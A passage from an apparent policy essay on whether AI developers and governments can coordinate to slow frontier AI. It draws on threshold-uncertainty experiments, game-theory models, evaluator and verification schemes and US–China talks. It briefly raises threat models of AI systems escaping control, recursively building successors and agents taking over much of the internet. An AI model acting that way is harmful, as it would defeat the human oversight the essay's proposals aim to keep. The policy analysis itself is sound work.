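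- When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.
- When both were uncertain, seven groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other three had at least an 80% chance of it.

A spinning wheel then decided the outcome for the four groups that still had a chance, and all four lost.

The reason is that buying more chips benefits the buyer less when the threshold is uncertain. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine students buy 135, the last student can save €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, so the buyer loses €0.80 overall, even though the chip is worth €2 to the whole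 group.

By the same arithmetic, buying the expensive chips is worthwhile only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
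|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10; the others had at least a 30% chance of escaping | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. Research could therefore greatly improve people's knowledge of the danger and still fail to produce cooperation. A later experimental study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cites earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, but warns that the added cooperation may not be enough to keep them safe.

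The experiments apply only partly to AI. Developers don't know at what capability a system would escape control, so they resemble the groups that failed. They are also in a worse position, because those groups knew the odds of each possible threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do better when they know these odds, while others find no significant difference.

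Other differences favour cooperation on AI. The students chose once and at the same time, whereas AI developers can watch their rivals for months and respond. A catastrophe would also be far worse than losing €15. If the loss in the game were €100, the dividing line would move to about 105 chips, and cooperation could be stable even with thresholds from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test a loss that large, but the calculation suggests that rivals could cooperate despite wide uncertainty if they all thought the catastrophe would be bad enough, which some rivals in the AI dispute don't.

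Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create their own penalty instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so each country wanted to join as long as the others did. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. Negotiators would have to choose a limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins, but countries would know the penalty for crossing it.

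### What the 2026 proposals would change

The employees' July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for tools to pace development, but it sets no limit on speed and is not binding. Its 1,386 signatories warn that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful in a trust game, where each side needs to know what the others would prefer, but it is not enough by itself. When the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment pledged 158 chips on average but bought 77.

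Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
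3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each year of work now raises the threshold more, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

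Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Evaluators could shorten the delay before a rival learns of hidden progress, but only if they tell the rival. An evaluator who reports safety incidents to the public but keeps the company's progress confidential would not shorten it.

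Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty is the rival's decision to race, so transparency can be enough when both companies prefer pacing to a joint race. If either company does not, only an outside penalty will restrain it.

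In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build their own successors. Unlike any voluntary agreement, such a law would meet Karpf's objection and bind a company that thought the danger small, but it would not bind developers abroad.

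The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on September 29, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures could show whether a company follows its own rules, but none limits how fast it develops AI. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that stopped complying would risk little besides its reputation.

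The US–China dialogue begins with sharing information. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which both governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

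Neither government promised to slow down, but the talks could still bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which better monitoring can't do. The governments may find shared tests more persuasive than each other's warnings, because each has a reason to exaggerate the danger if that would slow the other down. In the threshold experiments, students who faced wide uncertainty likewise said they had chosen their proposals mainly to get others to contribute.

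### Verifying a speed limit

Some limits are much easier to check than others. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count.

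Amodei offers SALT as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement. The newspaper objects that outsiders cannot measure the rate of self-improvement, since a data centre training a successor model looks the same to them as one answering users' questions. A limit on inputs such as chips would be easier to check, but Amodei admits that companies might find ways around it.

This makes embedded evaluators more important, and it also explains why they are easier to use within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI can admit the same American organisation, but China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors the other trusts. Those inspectors might learn how to build the models they monitor.

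Rivals can sustain restraint without perfect verification. In the example with a 15% hazard, pacing continues as long as each company discovers the other's progress within about three years. If the hazard is 12%, each has to discover the other's progress within 13 months. Companies therefore need more intrusive inspections when they think racing is less dangerous.

The New Indian Express also reports that Amodei's essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Starting with the lower levels would let the two governments test their inspections where cheating would gain them less. But this would take time, and Amodei expects that a group of AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

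### Promises that depend on others

A company that fears being the only one to stop can promise to stop if the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sustain pacing under a rule that each paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure from pacing. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this rule works if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

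The rule is harsh if monitoring makes mistakes. Suppose a false alarm starts a permanent race once every ten years on average. With a 15% hazard, the value of pacing in the example falls from 5 to about 4.7. That is still better than racing from the start, but the false alarm leaves both companies in a race that neither wanted. Real agreements would need a way to investigate a suspected breach before anyone responded, but every month of investigation gives more time to a company that really is cheating.

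*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, applies conditional promises to test results. Evaluators would test leading models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, several developers would pause together. A developer that discovered a danger wouldn't fall behind by reporting it. It might still prefer not to look for dangers, since a failure would stop its own work too. Outside evaluators would therefore have to run the tests or check them.

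Such a scheme also replaces an unknown threshold with a visible one. A failed test doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but developers know in advance which results require them to stop. This helps only if breaking the promise to stop has consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg's students nearly always kept their pledges when a known danger gave them a reason to, but mostly broke them otherwise.

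Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will influence its rivals. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, and those companies then adopt it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff at little cost. Slowing down gives up revenue, so competitors have less reason to copy it. Leading the industry strengthens the effect, but Amodei concedes that it also speeds up the whole field. thezvi considers this a bad trade. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence in return for safety standards that remain far too low.

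### Surveillance

Max Hodak's warning about a surveillance state was a response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, would be exempt. Hendrycks used to favour narrower technical rules but says the companies blocked them for years.

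The exemptions answer part of Hodak's objection. If the restrictions cover only the largest training runs, inspectors would have to watch a limited number of data centres and could leave ordinary users alone. They would still need to know what those data centres were doing, because a company could describe a general model as a narrow one.

Inspections would also become more intrusive the longer a pause lasted, because cheaper training would gradually bring more sites under inspection. A pause of a year or two, or a speed limit with evaluators inside a few companies, could end before that happened. Governments could reduce the risk further by setting an expiry date for the inspectors' powers, though they could also vote to extend them.

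### Protection for incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit established companies, because new ones can't afford to comply with complicated rules. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article points out that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

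In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race it wants to slow. He accepts that Amodei's worry may be sincere but doesn't think an industry can police itself.

These are good reasons to keep companies from writing the rules or choosing their own inspectors, but weaker reasons to reject pacing, because limiting how fast the most capable models advance restricts the leading companies first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the trailing company develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader at some point stops and waits. A leader that wanted to protect its position would gain more from requiring expensive paperwork of every company than from a limit on the most capable models.

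A badly designed limit could protect the leading companies once several had reached it, since a newcomer could match them but never overtake them. Letting competitors agree on a development speed might also make it easier for them to agree on prices. A government could reduce both dangers by setting the limit itself, exempting developers well below the frontier, and paying the evaluators from a levy so that no company was their customer. This would also make the evaluators' reports more credible to rivals, who have no reason to slow down if they think someone else has paid for the findings.

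### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes American companies can slow down together without losing their country's lead, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China.

A lead makes some restraint possible without an agreement. Suppose an American developer is at the safety threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of a Chinese rival. If the rival keeps racing, it will catch up in two years if the American company slows to half speed, or in one year if the company stops. Until then, the American company has the most advanced AI, so its restraint keeps both countries safe. Once the rival catches up, that protection ends, and the United States needs either an agreement or a much higher safety threshold.

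Export controls would lengthen that period by slowing the rival, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". If the Chinese government believed this, it would treat American safety warnings as a tactic.

The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to make a related criticism. It argues that Amodei's plan fits the outcome in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, and that the laggard stops racing when it sees catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips but only a single sentence to exchanging information about incidents with China. The newspaper also cites President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". Both governments have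 less to gain from an agreement the more strongly each believes that the winner takes everything.

Amodei could reply that China has no reason to negotiate if it expects to overtake the United States anyway. That is a fair point about bargaining power, but chip export controls slow Chinese development whether or not Beijing cooperates, so they don't reward cooperation. Offering to relax some of them in return for inspections would give China a reason to accept a limit even if it thought the danger was small. The offer would be risky, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.
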